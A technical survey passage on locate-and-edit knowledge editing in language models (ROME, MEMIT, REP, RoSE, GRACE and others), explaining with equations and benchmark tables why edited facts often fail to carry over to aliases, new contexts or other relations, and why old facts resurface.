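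*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identified single MLP neurons in pretrained models that respond to particular entities. It replaced the entity's name in a question with the placeholder "X" and activated the matching neuron there. Given five attempts at each question, the model answered 63.3% of 109 questions that it could answer with the name. When another entity's neuron was activated instead, it answered 1.8%. This suggests that if an alias activates the same neuron as the usual name, any fact the model retrieves through that neuron should be available under both names. However, these facts came from pretraining, where the models had probably met them in many forms. A fact learned in a short fine-tuning run may not depend on the same neuron.

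## Edit keys: why another name or a new opening misses the edit

After fine-tuning, it takes an experiment to find out which names bring up a new fact. ROME and the methods built on it write a fact under one input vector, the key. For these methods, much of the answer comes from a formula that gives the share of the edit that reaches any other input.

### The ROME and MEMIT updates

ROME changes only W, the second matrix of one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear memory. The columns of K are the keys the layer already uses, and the columns of V are the values stored under them. If W is the least-squares solution of WK ≈ V, it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

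The edit adds a new pair: a key kₑ, which represents the subject, and a value vₑ, which leads the model to the new object. The edited matrix W′ should store this pair exactly and disturb the old pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′kₑ = vₑ

With a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint, the minimum satisfies W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + gkₑᵀ for some vector g. Writing C for KKᵀ and substituting WC for VKᵀ gives W′ = W + gkₑᵀC⁻¹. The constraint then fixes g:

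W′ = W + (vₑ − Wkₑ) kₑᵀC⁻¹ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

This is a rank-one change, a column vector times a row vector. The column, vₑ − Wkₑ, is the content of the edit, and the row determines which inputs receive it. Nobody can list the keys a model acquired in pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the layer's inputs on a sample of Wikipedia text.

For any other input with key k, the edited layer produces

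W′k = Wk + f(k) (vₑ − Wkₑ), where f(k) = kᵀC⁻¹kₑ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

So f(k) is the share of the edit that this input receives, and it equals 1 at the edit key itself. The numerator is the whitened similarity of the two keys. C⁻¹ gives little weight to directions in which ordinary keys are large and much more to those in which they are small.

In a two-dimensional example, let C = diag(4, 0.25), so that ordinary keys are large in the first coordinate and small in the second.

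| Input | Key | Cosine with the edit key | Share of the edit, using C | Share if the identity replaces C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited name | (2, 0.5) | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Alias | (2, −0.1) | 0.96 | 40% | 93% |
| A different subject | (2, −0.5) | 0.88 | 0% | 88% |

The alias's key points in almost the same direction as the edited name's key, yet the alias receives less than half of the edit. ROME uses C anyway because without C, the different subject would receive most of an unrelated edit (last row).

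MEMIT writes many facts at once and replaces the exact constraint with a compromise between the new pairs and the old ones. With the edit keys as the columns of Kₑ and their values as the columns of Vₑ, the change to one layer is

ΔW = (Vₑ − WKₑ) Kₑᵀ (λC + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹

where λ sets how strongly the method protects old knowledge. For a single fact, the share becomes kᵀC⁻¹kₑ / (λ + kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ). The edited name now receives slightly less than the full edit, and the alias still receives 40% of whatever the edited name does. Each of the layers that MEMIT edits has its own keys.

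Later methods favour the uncommon directions even more strongly. AlphaEdit's projection discards the directions ordinary keys use most. If it discarded the whole first coordinate in the example, the alias would get a small push away from the new fact. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) compute the keys of 10,000 entities, find the directions these keys share, and subtract them from the edit key. They report that this preserves other knowledge much better than AlphaEdit, without weakening the edits. But they tested generalisation with reworded prompts, and the example suggests that this kind of precision would reduce generalisation most for aliases.

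### What can change a key

ROME takes the key from inside the MLP, after the first matrix and the nonlinear function, at the last token of the subject's name. Words after the name cannot affect the key, so only changing the name or the text before it can change how strongly the edit applies.

ROME's edit key is an average over random openings xⱼ, placed before the subject s:

kₑ = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s)

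The averaged key may not match the key of any particular prompt, including the prompt that taught the fact.

### A mismatch in ROME's own code

In some cases a single ROME edit ruined the model, leaving it to repeat one word endlessly. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced this to a difference between the published equation and the published code. The code used the averaged key kₑ in some places and the key of the bare prompt, k₀, in others:

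ΔW = (vₑ − Wk₀) kₑᵀC⁻¹ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹k₀)

This does little harm when the two keys are similar. When they are nearly unrelated, the denominator is close to zero, so the change to the weights becomes enormous.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found and measured the same mismatch. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary facts and 0.04 for facts whose edits ruined the model. An input with a similarity of 9.60 to the averaged key would therefore receive 240 times the intended edit. After the worst of these edits, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 69 to about 26,000.

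In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all of these facts had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and in these two models its state is nearly the same whatever the word is. In the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens were on average 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. This problem mostly doesn't affect Llama and Mistral models because their tokenizers put a special marker before the text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, the same edits ruined those models too.

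Gupta and colleagues then tested each kind of key on 5,000 edits from CounterFact. Their r-ROME uses only the averaged key, and p-ROME uses only the bare key. The table gives the share of reworded prompts for which the new object was more probable than the old one.

| Keys | GPT-2 XL, separate edits | GPT-J, separate edits | GPT-J, all edits in succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as in the original code | 96.4% | 96.3% | 59.1% |
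| Averaged (r-ROME) | 95.8% | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Bare (p-ROME) | 88.7% | 97.0% | 94.1% |

When many edits accumulate, consistency matters far more than the choice of key. Averaging over openings does improve results on reworded prompts, by about 7 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and 2 in GPT-J.

It doesn't help when the subject opens the prompt. Yang and colleagues made the same correction as r-ROME, calling it C-ROME, and applied it to the facts that had caused the damage. The models stayed intact, but most of the edits now failed even on the trained prompt:

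| Model | Trained prompt | Trained prompt after a random opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2% | 100% |
| GPT-J | 30.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.7% | 91.3% |

Both columns use the same weights, name and question. They differ only in a few irrelevant words, taken from the openings used for the averaged key, that bring the subject's key close to it. This directly shows that a fact can be in the weights and fail to appear because the key doesn't match. The Llama 2 figure is less general because it comes from an unexplained group of 21 facts whose subjects end in a full stop. Even with the opening added, success on rewordings was only 17–33% for these facts, so the key was not their only problem.

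### Openings that bring back the old fact

The topic of an opening can also interfere with an edit. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, note that MEMIT's own openings, which start with words such as "The" or "Because", are bland and have little bearing on the fact. They tested edits after sentences related to the fact. For example, if an edit makes Michael Jordan a soccer player, the test prompt might follow a sentence about FIBA, the governing body of basketball.

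These results are for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits. An edit counted as successful only if the model's output contained the new object and never mentioned the old one. CoRE is the paper's own method.

| Sentence before the prompt | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Mentions the new object | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Mentions the subject | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Mentions something linked to the old object | 72.7% | 83.1% |
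| Mentions the old object | 46.4% | 55.4% |

Any such sentence can shift the subject's key, but that does not obviously explain why sentences about the old object do so much more damage. Competition at the end of the prompt better explains most of this pattern. The final token can attend directly to "FIBA", which supports the old answer even if the state at "Jordan" carries the new one. Park and colleagues found that such words often received more of the final token's attention than anything else in the sentence. Placing the word alone before the prompt did as much damage as the full sentence.

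The interference was stronger in a chat format. When the related sentence came in the user's message, MEMIT succeeded 73.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% after a random sentence in the same position.

CoRE builds its openings from the subject, the old object and the new object, and penalises differences between the hidden states that these openings produce. It improves both the key and the value, so we can't tell from its gains which of them caused the failures. EMMET, another method in the comparison, scored 78.0% after a mention of the old object, which was better than CoRE. But its edits cut the model's average score on five tests of general ability from 49.9 to 7.4. Much of its robustness may therefore come from an edit that affects nearly everything.

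### Two limits on similarity

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, ask how similar two keys must be for an edit to carry over. They simplify the model so that the edited layer influences the answer through a single attention layer. For every key k that belongs to the edited subject, they require

kᵀC⁻¹kₑ ≥ (ε₁ + ε₂) / (a ‖vₑ‖)

and for every key that belongs to anything else,

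|kᵀC⁻¹kₑ| ≤ ε₃ / (b ‖vₑ‖)

Here ε₁ is the old object's lead in the model's scores before the edit, ε₂ is the lead the new object should have afterwards, and ε₃ is the lead that another subject's correct answer has over the new object. The constants a and b limit how far the edit can move those scores.

Making the value vector larger lowers both thresholds by the same factor. This can make the edit work for an alias with low similarity, but it also puts less similar subjects at risk. If the keys of aliases and other subjects overlap, no value vector is large enough to make the edit work for every alias and small enough to leave the other subjects unchanged.

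Only the first condition is necessary according to Yan and colleagues' derivation, although they present both as necessary. They derive the second from the largest effect the edit could have, so a subject that exceeds the limit may or may not change.

They then measured the similarities in Llama 2 7B for 100 facts, scaled so that the edit key scores 1. They tested each subject with ten alternative names written by a language model, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", and ten random orderings of its tokens. Both changes generally reduced the similarity below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding an unrelated opening of 512 tokens reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9.

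They also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages with similar keys. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending in "Kobe", presumably Kobe Bryant, and the closest for the BMW Z3 was one ending in "The Toyota Celica". A search that large will find some close match for almost any key. The scores for these matches are not on the same scale as the 0.4, so they don't show how much of an edit would reach Kobe Bryant. ROME left about 96% of related facts unchanged in the same study, which suggests that serious collisions are uncommon.

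### Teaching the model which names belong together

Yan and colleagues' remedy, REP, is a small trained adapter placed between the key and the matrix W. It computes

adapted key = k + gate(k) · proj(k)

where proj is a learned correction and the gate determines, for each token, whether to apply it. Training pulls the keys of a subject's alternative names towards the edit key, as measured by whitened similarity, and penalises any movement of the edit key itself. The adapter never sees the new object during this training.

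The table shows success rates on CounterFact in Llama 2 7B. The adapter was trained on the "seen" names and orderings but not the "unseen" ones.

| Test | ROME | r-ROME | MEMIT | ROME with REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Renamed subject, seen | 61.0% | 58.9% | 73.3% | 88.0% |
| Renamed subject, unseen | 62.6% | 61.7% | 73.4% | 75.5% |
| Shuffled subject, seen | 13.0% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 59.9% |
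| Shuffled subject, unseen | 13.7% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 28.7% |
| Long unrelated opening, unseen | 89.8% | 90.7% | 94.3% | 91.3% |

The correction in r-ROME does not help with renamed subjects. That makes sense, because it averages over different openings but keeps the name the same.

ROME's 61% on renamed subjects is also surprisingly high for keys that mostly score below 0.4. Evidently, less than half of an edit is often enough for it to succeed. Some of the alternative names may also be easy, since "Republic of Slovenia", for example, ends in the same word as the original name. The aliases in Yao and colleagues' tests, where ROME scored 37.4% on GPT-J, were perhaps further from the original. Failure on shuffled names is weaker evidence against an editing method, because a shuffled name doesn't clearly refer to anyone.

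The REP adapter improves ROME by 27 points on the names it trained on and by 13 on unseen names. The difference suggests that REP partly memorises the training names. On unseen names, ROME with REP does only slightly better than plain MEMIT. MEMIT edits several layers, so a name that doesn't match the key in one layer may match it in another, but MEMIT also changed more related facts than ROME did. REP needs separate training, and Yan and colleagues tested it only on one edit at a time.

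A newer method starts from the same diagnosis. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, separate the "write problem", what to add to the hidden state, from the "address problem", which hidden states should receive it. They learn an address for each edit from paraphrases, from prompts that should not trigger the edit, and from prompts about the same subject with a different relation. A gate inside the edited MLP then adds the new fact only when the current state matches the address. (Other methods keep such a memory outside the original weights.)

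On prompts about subjects absent from training, the learned addresses matched 99.1% of the paraphrases that should trigger an edit, compared with 18.0% for unprocessed activations. So the hidden state contains the information needed to tell these prompts apart, but a plain similarity between activations uses it poorly.

The finished editor performed much worse. After 839 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the gates opened to 0.86 on average for the original requests but only 0.057 for rephrasings. Across all models and datasets, ALOE gave the new answer to 22–47% of rephrasings and left at least 98% of unrelated behaviour unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute the missed rephrasings to addresses that cover too few wordings, which the strict gate thresholds cannot compensate for.

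ALOE also builds its address from the whole request, including the relation, whereas a ROME key uses only the text through the subject's name. Using the whole request protects other facts about the subject, but it also means that words after the name can change whether the edit applies, which is closer to how the last-token route behaves.

### When several facts share a subject

A ROME key represents the subject alone, so two facts about Slovenia have the same key. Because one key can lead to only one value, editing methods look for a single value that satisfies all the new facts. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) studied MEMIT-Merge, a version of MEMIT that does this. The edited model stated the facts well in the trained wording but often failed when the prompt was a question with instructions. For instance, after an edit moved Imo State to Merthyr Tydfil in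 Wales, the model answered such a question with "Poland".

In Qwen2.5 7B, the subject's keys were very similar across statements, questions and instructions, with raw cosines of 0.88 to 0.92. To explain why the edits still failed, Liu and colleagues compared two quantities. The deviation is how far the edit's contribution to the layer's output moves when the prompt changes form. The tolerance is the largest random shift in the value that still leaves the new object with a probability of at least 90% in the trained wording.

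| Quantity | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance, one fact per subject | 92.9 | 10.2 |
| Tolerance, several facts per subject | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| Deviation, using C | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| Deviation, identity in place of C | 17.4 | 2.2 |

With several facts per subject, the deviation exceeds the tolerance in both models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to C, which they call a "covariance trap" because it turns a small difference between two keys into a large one if the difference lies in a direction that ordinary keys rarely use. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the deviation by a third in Qwen, bringing it within the tolerance. In Llama, the deviation fell only from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the tolerance of 1.7.

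For a ROME edit, this deviation is the share formula in another form. The edit contributes f(k)(vₑ − Wkₑ) to the output, so a change of prompt moves that contribution by

|1 − f(k)| · ‖vₑ − Wkₑ‖

which is the missing share of the edit times its size. In the two-dimensional example, the alias deviates by 60% of the edit with C and by 7% with the identity.

The formula also exposes two weaknesses in the argument. First, the deviation always points from the new value towards the old one, but Liu and colleagues measured tolerance with shifts in random directions. A model may well tolerate a random shift of 23 but not a shift of the same size towards the old answer. Second, their proof that C amplifies the deviation assumes that kₑᵀC⁻¹(k − kₑ) is close to zero. If it were, f(k) would be close to 1 and there would be hardly any deviation to explain, so the measurements support the covariance trap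 better than the proof does.

Their remedy, RoSE, uses the identity in place of C and also optimises the value over eight wordings of each fact, which raises the tolerance. On questions with instructions, it improved on MEMIT-Merge as follows:

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT-Merge | Qwen2.5 7B, RoSE | Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT-Merge | Llama 3.1 8B, RoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts | 75.5% | 86.7% | 75.1% | 87.3% |
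| Paraphrases | 52.8% | 63.8% | 58.5% | 66.9% |
| Unrelated facts | 63.8% | 63.3% | 65.2% | 64.8% |

Removing either part of RoSE made the results worse, so the gain doesn't come from the identity matrix alone.

The edits hardly affected unrelated facts, which seems to contradict the third row of the two-dimensional example. This is because keys of different subjects overlap much less in these models than in the example, with average cosines of about 0.04 in Qwen and 0.11 in Llama. Closely related names are an exception. The keys for iPhone 11 and iPhone 16 had a cosine of about 0.5, and after an edit gave the iPhone 16 a false maker, the model named the same maker for the iPhone 11. The same error occurred with MEMIT-Merge, which keeps C.

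### Are keys stable or not?

Yan and colleagues conclude that keys change drastically when the wording changes, while Liu and colleagues conclude that they barely change. Most of this conflict comes from differences in what the studies varied and how they measured the result. Yan and colleagues replaced the subject's name and reported whitened similarity. Liu and colleagues kept the name, changed the form of the prompt and reported raw cosine. The alias in the example shows that a cosine of 0.96 is compatible with a share of 40%.

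Yan and colleagues' long openings and Liu and colleagues' instructions are the most comparable changes, since both keep the name and alter the text before it. The whitened similarity of 0.2 to 0.9 in one study and the raw cosine of about 0.9 in the other could easily describe the same kind of change. The outcomes are also consistent. When ROME had written one fact per subject, it still succeeded on about 90% of prompts with a long opening, and Liu and colleagues found a wide tolerance in the same case.

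Liu and colleagues' tests of RoSE varied the question but kept the subject's name, so they don't show whether dropping C would help with aliases. If an alias's key differs from the original name's key mainly in uncommon directions, as in the example, most of the edit would carry over to the alias without C. If the two keys are hardly more alike than those of unrelated subjects, dropping C won't help, and the editing method needs to include the alias during the edit, as REP does. The raw cosine between the two keys would show which is the case, but neither study reports it.

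### Earlier layers have steadier keys

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, compared the subject's key in GPT-J under an edit prompt and under a rewording of that prompt. Across 500 facts from MQUAKE, the average raw cosine similarity fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Liu and colleagues found a similar but smaller decline between layers 7 and 11 of Qwen. A likely reason is that each layer's attention adds more of the preceding text to the subject's state.

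Edits carried over less well in later layers too:

| Test of a ROME edit in GPT-J | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, trained prompt | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 94.0% |
| CounterFact, rewordings | 99.5% | 98.5% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| MQUAKE, edited fact asked as a question | 92.5% | 89.6% | 72.5% | 31.7% |

The edits at layer 20 still worked in the trained wording, so the new value was strong enough to produce the answer there. Key mismatch could plausibly explain some of the remaining decline, but it can't explain all of it, because a rewording that changes only the words after the subject leaves the key intact. A later edit also leaves fewer layers in which a new wording can retrieve the fact.

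Writing the same fact at five layers between 5 and 20 raised the MQUAKE score to 97.5%. However, only 16.8% of neighbouring CounterFact subjects kept their original answer, down from 76.3% with an edit at layer 5 alone.

The best layer may be different for aliases. At an early layer, the model has done little of the processing needed to link "Prince Rogers Nelson" with "Prince", so the two names' keys may be far apart, even though each key changes little across openings. A later layer may represent the names more similarly, but its keys also contain more of the surrounding text. He and colleagues compared rewordings of a prompt rather than alternative names, so their preference for early layers may not apply to aliases.

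## Edit values: what is written at the subject, and what is left in place

The key determines which inputs an edit affects, and the value is what the edit writes for them. ROME can take the key from the model's own activations, but it has to search for the value because the unedited model has no state in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The search optimises the answer to a single prompt, so the edited state can behave unexpectedly when a different question follows the tower's name.

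### How ROME finds the value

Meng and colleagues substitute a trial vector z for the output of the edited MLP at the subject's last token. They leave the weights alone at this stage and adjust z by gradient descent to minimise

L(z) = (1/N) Σ −log P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) + KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

Here P is the original model, P_z is the model with z in place, p is the edit prompt, o* is the new object, and the xⱼ are random openings like those in the key calculation. The first term rewards a high probability for the new object. The second penalises any change in what the model predicts after p′, which has the form "Eiffel Tower is a". This is meant to prevent "essence drift", in which the edited model treats the subject as a different kind of thing.

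The search runs for at most 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.5 and stops early if the loss falls to 0.05, which requires a probability of roughly 95% for the new object. ROME then writes the result into the weights as the value vₑ.

The second term doesn't always work. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model generated text describing the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office.

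### Why the value can ignore the relation

The state at "Tower" is the same whichever question follows, so one value has to work for all of them. The loss covers only the question about the city and, more loosely, the continuation of "is a".

Suppose, as a simplification, that the value has two useful coordinates. The model reads the first, c, only when the prompt is about the tower's city, and the second, d, on every prompt. The edit then raises the score for "Rome" by c + d on prompts about the city and by d on prompts about the tower's color. The first term of the loss depends only on the sum, so c = 10, d = 0 is as good as c = 0, d = 10. Gradient descent from zero increases both equally and ends at c = d = 5. The score for "Rome" then rises by 5 on prompts about color, which multiplies its probability relative to any other answer by about 150.

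The second term restrains d only if "Rome" becomes more likely after "Eiffel Tower is a". City names rarely follow "a", so the restraint may be weak.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, describe the same ambiguity in MEMIT. An edit can mean either "update this relation of the subject" or "output the new object whenever the subject appears", and both fit the edit prompt. They argue that the choice between these solutions depends on details of the method that are not specified by the objective.

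### How often the new object intrudes

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces EVOKE, a benchmark to measure this. Its questions for edited models involve the subject or the relation, but the new object is never the right answer. The table shows the average probability of the new object in GPT-J, with examples for an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft.

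| Question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was Microsoft founded? | 0.6% | 54.2% | 33.5% | 37.5% |
| Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 56.5% |
| Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.3% | 41.0% | 25.8% | 42.5% |

ROME and MEMIT associate the new object with the subject and hardly at all with the relation, as expected, since they make their edits at the subject's last token. Fine-tuning associates the new object with both the subject and the relation.

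In the third row, ROME also raised the average probability of the correct university from 5.2% to 18.0%, compared with 8.9% for fine-tuning. The value it writes therefore carries some information that the model can use as a step towards another answer, but it also strongly pushes the model to say "Steve Jobs".

Newer models have the same problem. Ye and colleagues ran MEMIT on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. When asked about a different relation of the same subject, the edited models assigned the new object a higher probability than the correct answer in 70–75% of cases, up from 2–6% before the edit.

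Part of the explanation is that an edit can change how much attention the subject receives. An attention head's weight on a token depends on that token's state, so the search can raise the new object's probability by making later heads attend more to the subject. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured this in GPT-J after ROME edits. On questions about the subject's other relations, the share of cases in which the correct answer was more probable than the new object fell from 79.7% to 11.9%. The new object tended to be more probable where the final token's attention to the subject increased most, especially when a few heads accounted for the increase.

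Wang and colleagues then replaced the edited model's attention weights with the original model's in ten consecutive middle-to-upper layers. This cut the new object's probability by 54.0% on one of their two tests and 89.6% on the other. Because the edited state was still there, much of the intrusion came from how strongly the final token attended to it.

The remedies that worked also fit the two-coordinate picture. Zhang and colleagues found that adding paraphrases of the edit prompt worsened MEMIT's intrusion, whereas adding facts about the subject's other relations reduced it. Paraphrases still reward c + d, but a fact about another relation penalises d directly. Zhang and colleagues' own method, LTI, trains the edited model to match what the unedited model computes when the new fact is in its prompt. With ROME in GPT-J, LTI cut the new object's probability from 54.2% to 10.2% on questions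 about other relations and from 41.0% to 11.1% on two-step questions. However, the correct answer to the two-step questions became no more likely (17.2%, against 18.0% with plain ROME).

Some of the problem comes from an engineering choice, the learning rate of 0.5 that most later methods inherited from ROME and MEMIT. Ye and colleagues found that this rate produces subject states far larger than normal. Many methods then rescale the result, but it still lies outside the usual range. Lowering the rate to 0.01 brought the states back to normal, and plain MEMIT with this change beat MEMIT with LTI on every measure in Llama 3.1 8B.

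### Several facts under one key

If MEMIT writes n facts about one subject under the same key k, its update formula gives

W′k = Wk + ns/(λ + ns) · (v̄ − Wk), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k

and v̄ is the average of the n separate values. Unless λ is large, the layer outputs something close to that average. With two facts, each value contributes half of the output, and with 100 facts, a hundredth. ROME, which writes one fact at a time, has a different problem. The second edit sets the output exactly to its own value, and nothing in the search for that value protects the first fact.

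Standard tests could easily miss this, because CounterFact averages only 1.1 facts per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces S2RKE, a benchmark of 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, with at least three facts for each. ROME, MEMIT and a MEMIT variant called PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. In a sequence of edits, the first edit also degraded far more when the last one concerned the same subject. Fine-tuning and MEND were barely affected, though they were less successful at editing to begin with.

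Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, isolated the effect with 100 facts of different kinds, such as a person's father or doctoral advisor. They compared a version where each fact is about a different person with one where all 100 are about the same person, John Smith. MEMIT's success rate on the John Smith facts fell below 50% when a batch contained only ten of them. The table gives success rates on the trained prompts with all 100 facts in the batch.

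| Model | MEMIT, 100 people | MEMIT, John Smith | MEMIT-Merge, John Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |

The keys do seem to be responsible. In "John Smith's doctoral advisor is", the key is identical for every relation. In "The name of the doctoral advisor of John Smith is", the relation comes first and changes the state at the name, so the keys differ somewhat. Dong and colleagues found that edits succeeded more often when the keys were further apart.

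MEMIT-Merge finds its shared value v by adding up the losses for all the facts:

v = argmin Σⱼ −log P_v(oⱼ | s, rⱼ)

MEMIT-Merge satisfied 51–71% of the 100 prompts about John Smith. A vector that made the model say the same thing after every mention of him could satisfy at most a few, so the later layers must have selected different answers from the same edited state, depending on the rest of the prompt. But this selection was rather brittle. Scores fell to 32–44% on reworded prompts, compared with 77–91% when each fact had its own subject, so the model may partly have been selecting by exact wording rather than by the relation.

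Liu and colleagues looked at why a shared value is fragile. For pairs of facts about one subject, the gradients that the search follows were almost at right angles, with cosines of about 0.04 to 0.08. Each fact therefore adds a separate requirement without conflicting with the other, which is how they explain the low tolerance they measured.

### What remains of the old fact

A ROME edit replaces one layer's output for one key and leaves the other layers as they were. Given the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found, some of those layers can supply the old fact by themselves, so much of it should survive the edit.

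Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested how easily the old object can be recovered after an edit. They trained a mask that sets some weights in an edited matrix to zero, using 3,000 edits at once so that the mask could not be specific to any one fact. They then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training, in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The mask zeroed 4.5–15.3% of the matrix's weights. The old object became more probable than the new one in 68–82% of cases, and the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60–78%.

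Surprisingly, one mask works for many unrelated facts. The edits apparently depend on a shared feature, plausibly excessive signal strength. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score by a factor of 35. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success fell from 98% to 38%. But ROME had to write through the masked layer in this test, so the result doesn't show that every successful edit needs the same weights.

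They conclude that ROME and MEMIT "hijack" attention to suppress the old fact. Their measurements are stronger evidence that the old fact survives than that the edits hijack attention. They found that the attention layers add far more to the new object's score than they had added to the old one's. But ordinary recall also relies on attention to carry the answer from the subject to the final token, so a successful subject-token edit should produce a rise of this kind. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern after fine-tuning, and even when the new fact was only in the prompt. In all these cases, middle-to-late attention promoted the new object, while attention and MLPs together lowered the old one's score. The attention weights that Wang and colleagues measured are better evidence that the model attends too much to an edited subject.

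### When the old answer returns

The old fact can also reappear without any further change to the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but returns to the old one in certain contexts, generally ones that suggest the old answer. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 100% on the trained prompts and 84–92% on rewordings, but the model gave the old answer 35–73% of the time in these contexts, depending on the type of context. For ROME, the range was 38–62%.

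These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues kept only test cases in which an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already failed. The earlier result from Park and colleagues, in which mentioning the old object roughly halved MEMIT's success, is probably a better guide.

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model with and without the added context and copied single hidden states from the first run into the second. Two places mattered:

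- At the subject's last token, copying an early-layer state made the new answer less likely, but the old answer did not overtake it.
- At the final token, copying a late-layer state made the old answer more likely than the new one.

Projecting the subject's state onto the vocabulary gave a consistent result. With the added context, the new answer was weaker in the early layers (roughly 5 to 15) but still ranked above the old one. So the context appears to weaken the edit at the subject without restoring the old fact there.

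The old answer enters at the final token instead, through a few attention heads in the late layers. Xie and colleagues switched off the heads whose output most clearly encoded the old answer. Across three models and two editing methods, the old answer's probability fell by 16–25 percentage points and the new answer's rose by 3–14. The old answer was still more likely on average in every case, so these heads explain only part of the reversal.

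It is less clear where the heads get the old answer. They may encode the original knowledge, as Xie and colleagues describe, or they may copy the answer from the contexts, which refer to it. Both would look much the same in these experiments. Telling them apart would require contexts that weaken the edit without mentioning the old answer.

A related failure appears when the form of the answer changes. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses the term "surface compliance" for models that generate the new answer after an edit but don't select it in a multiple-choice test. It also describes models that select the new answer but fail to generate it.

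### A new signal competing with an old one

These findings suggest that a subject-token edit often leaves the old fact in place and adds a new one that competes with it. At the final token, attention brings support n for the new object from the edited subject state, and everything the edit left unchanged contributes support b for the old object. The model gives the new answer when n is larger than b. A context that refers to the old answer can lower n by disturbing the subject's state and raise b through the late attention heads.

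Of the two routes, the edit has changed S but not R. If R can still produce the old object from the subject's identity, a larger value at the subject can outweigh this older last-token path but not remove it. Such a path is plausible, since Geva and colleagues found that MLPs at the last token sometimes produce the answer, and ROME and MEMIT do not edit the late MLPs. But Xie and colleagues traced the old answer's return mainly to attention, and found that the last token's MLPs tended to lower that answer's probability. Support for the old answer could also come from unedited layers at the subject's other tokens, or from the context.

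In the learning-rate result, a value of normal size was enough for Ye and colleagues' edits to succeed on ordinary prompts. This is evidence against the idea that overriding the old answer requires values so strong that the new object also appears in answers to other questions. But a normal-sized value may not be enough when the context favours the old answer. EVOKE includes no such contexts, so a weaker value might interfere less with the subject's other facts but let the old answer return more often.

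## Memory editors that switch on by hidden state

An edit that ROME or MEMIT writes at the subject affects every later question about that subject, including questions about other facts. Memory editors try to avoid this by leaving the original weights unchanged, storing each edit separately, and applying it only when the input matches a stored key. A developer can then delete one edit, or require a closer match for it, without disturbing anything else. But the edit has no effect on an input that doesn't match, whereas a ROME edit would at least partly affect it.

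### How GRACE stores an edit

The best-known memory editor is GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (2022). It attaches a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry has three parts:

- The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model processed the edit prompt.
- The value is a vector that replaces the layer's output. Gradient descent adjusts it for up to 100 steps so that the model gives the new answer.
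- The radius sets how far another state can be from the key and still match.

For a new input with state h, GRACE finds the nearest key kᵢ by Euclidean distance. If ‖h − kᵢ‖ is smaller than the radius εᵢ, the layer outputs the stored value vᵢ. Otherwise the layer runs as usual.

When a new edit arrives, GRACE compares its state with the existing keys:

| Position of the new state | Action |
|---|---|
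| Farther from the nearest key than that key's radius plus the initial radius | Add an entry with the initial radius |
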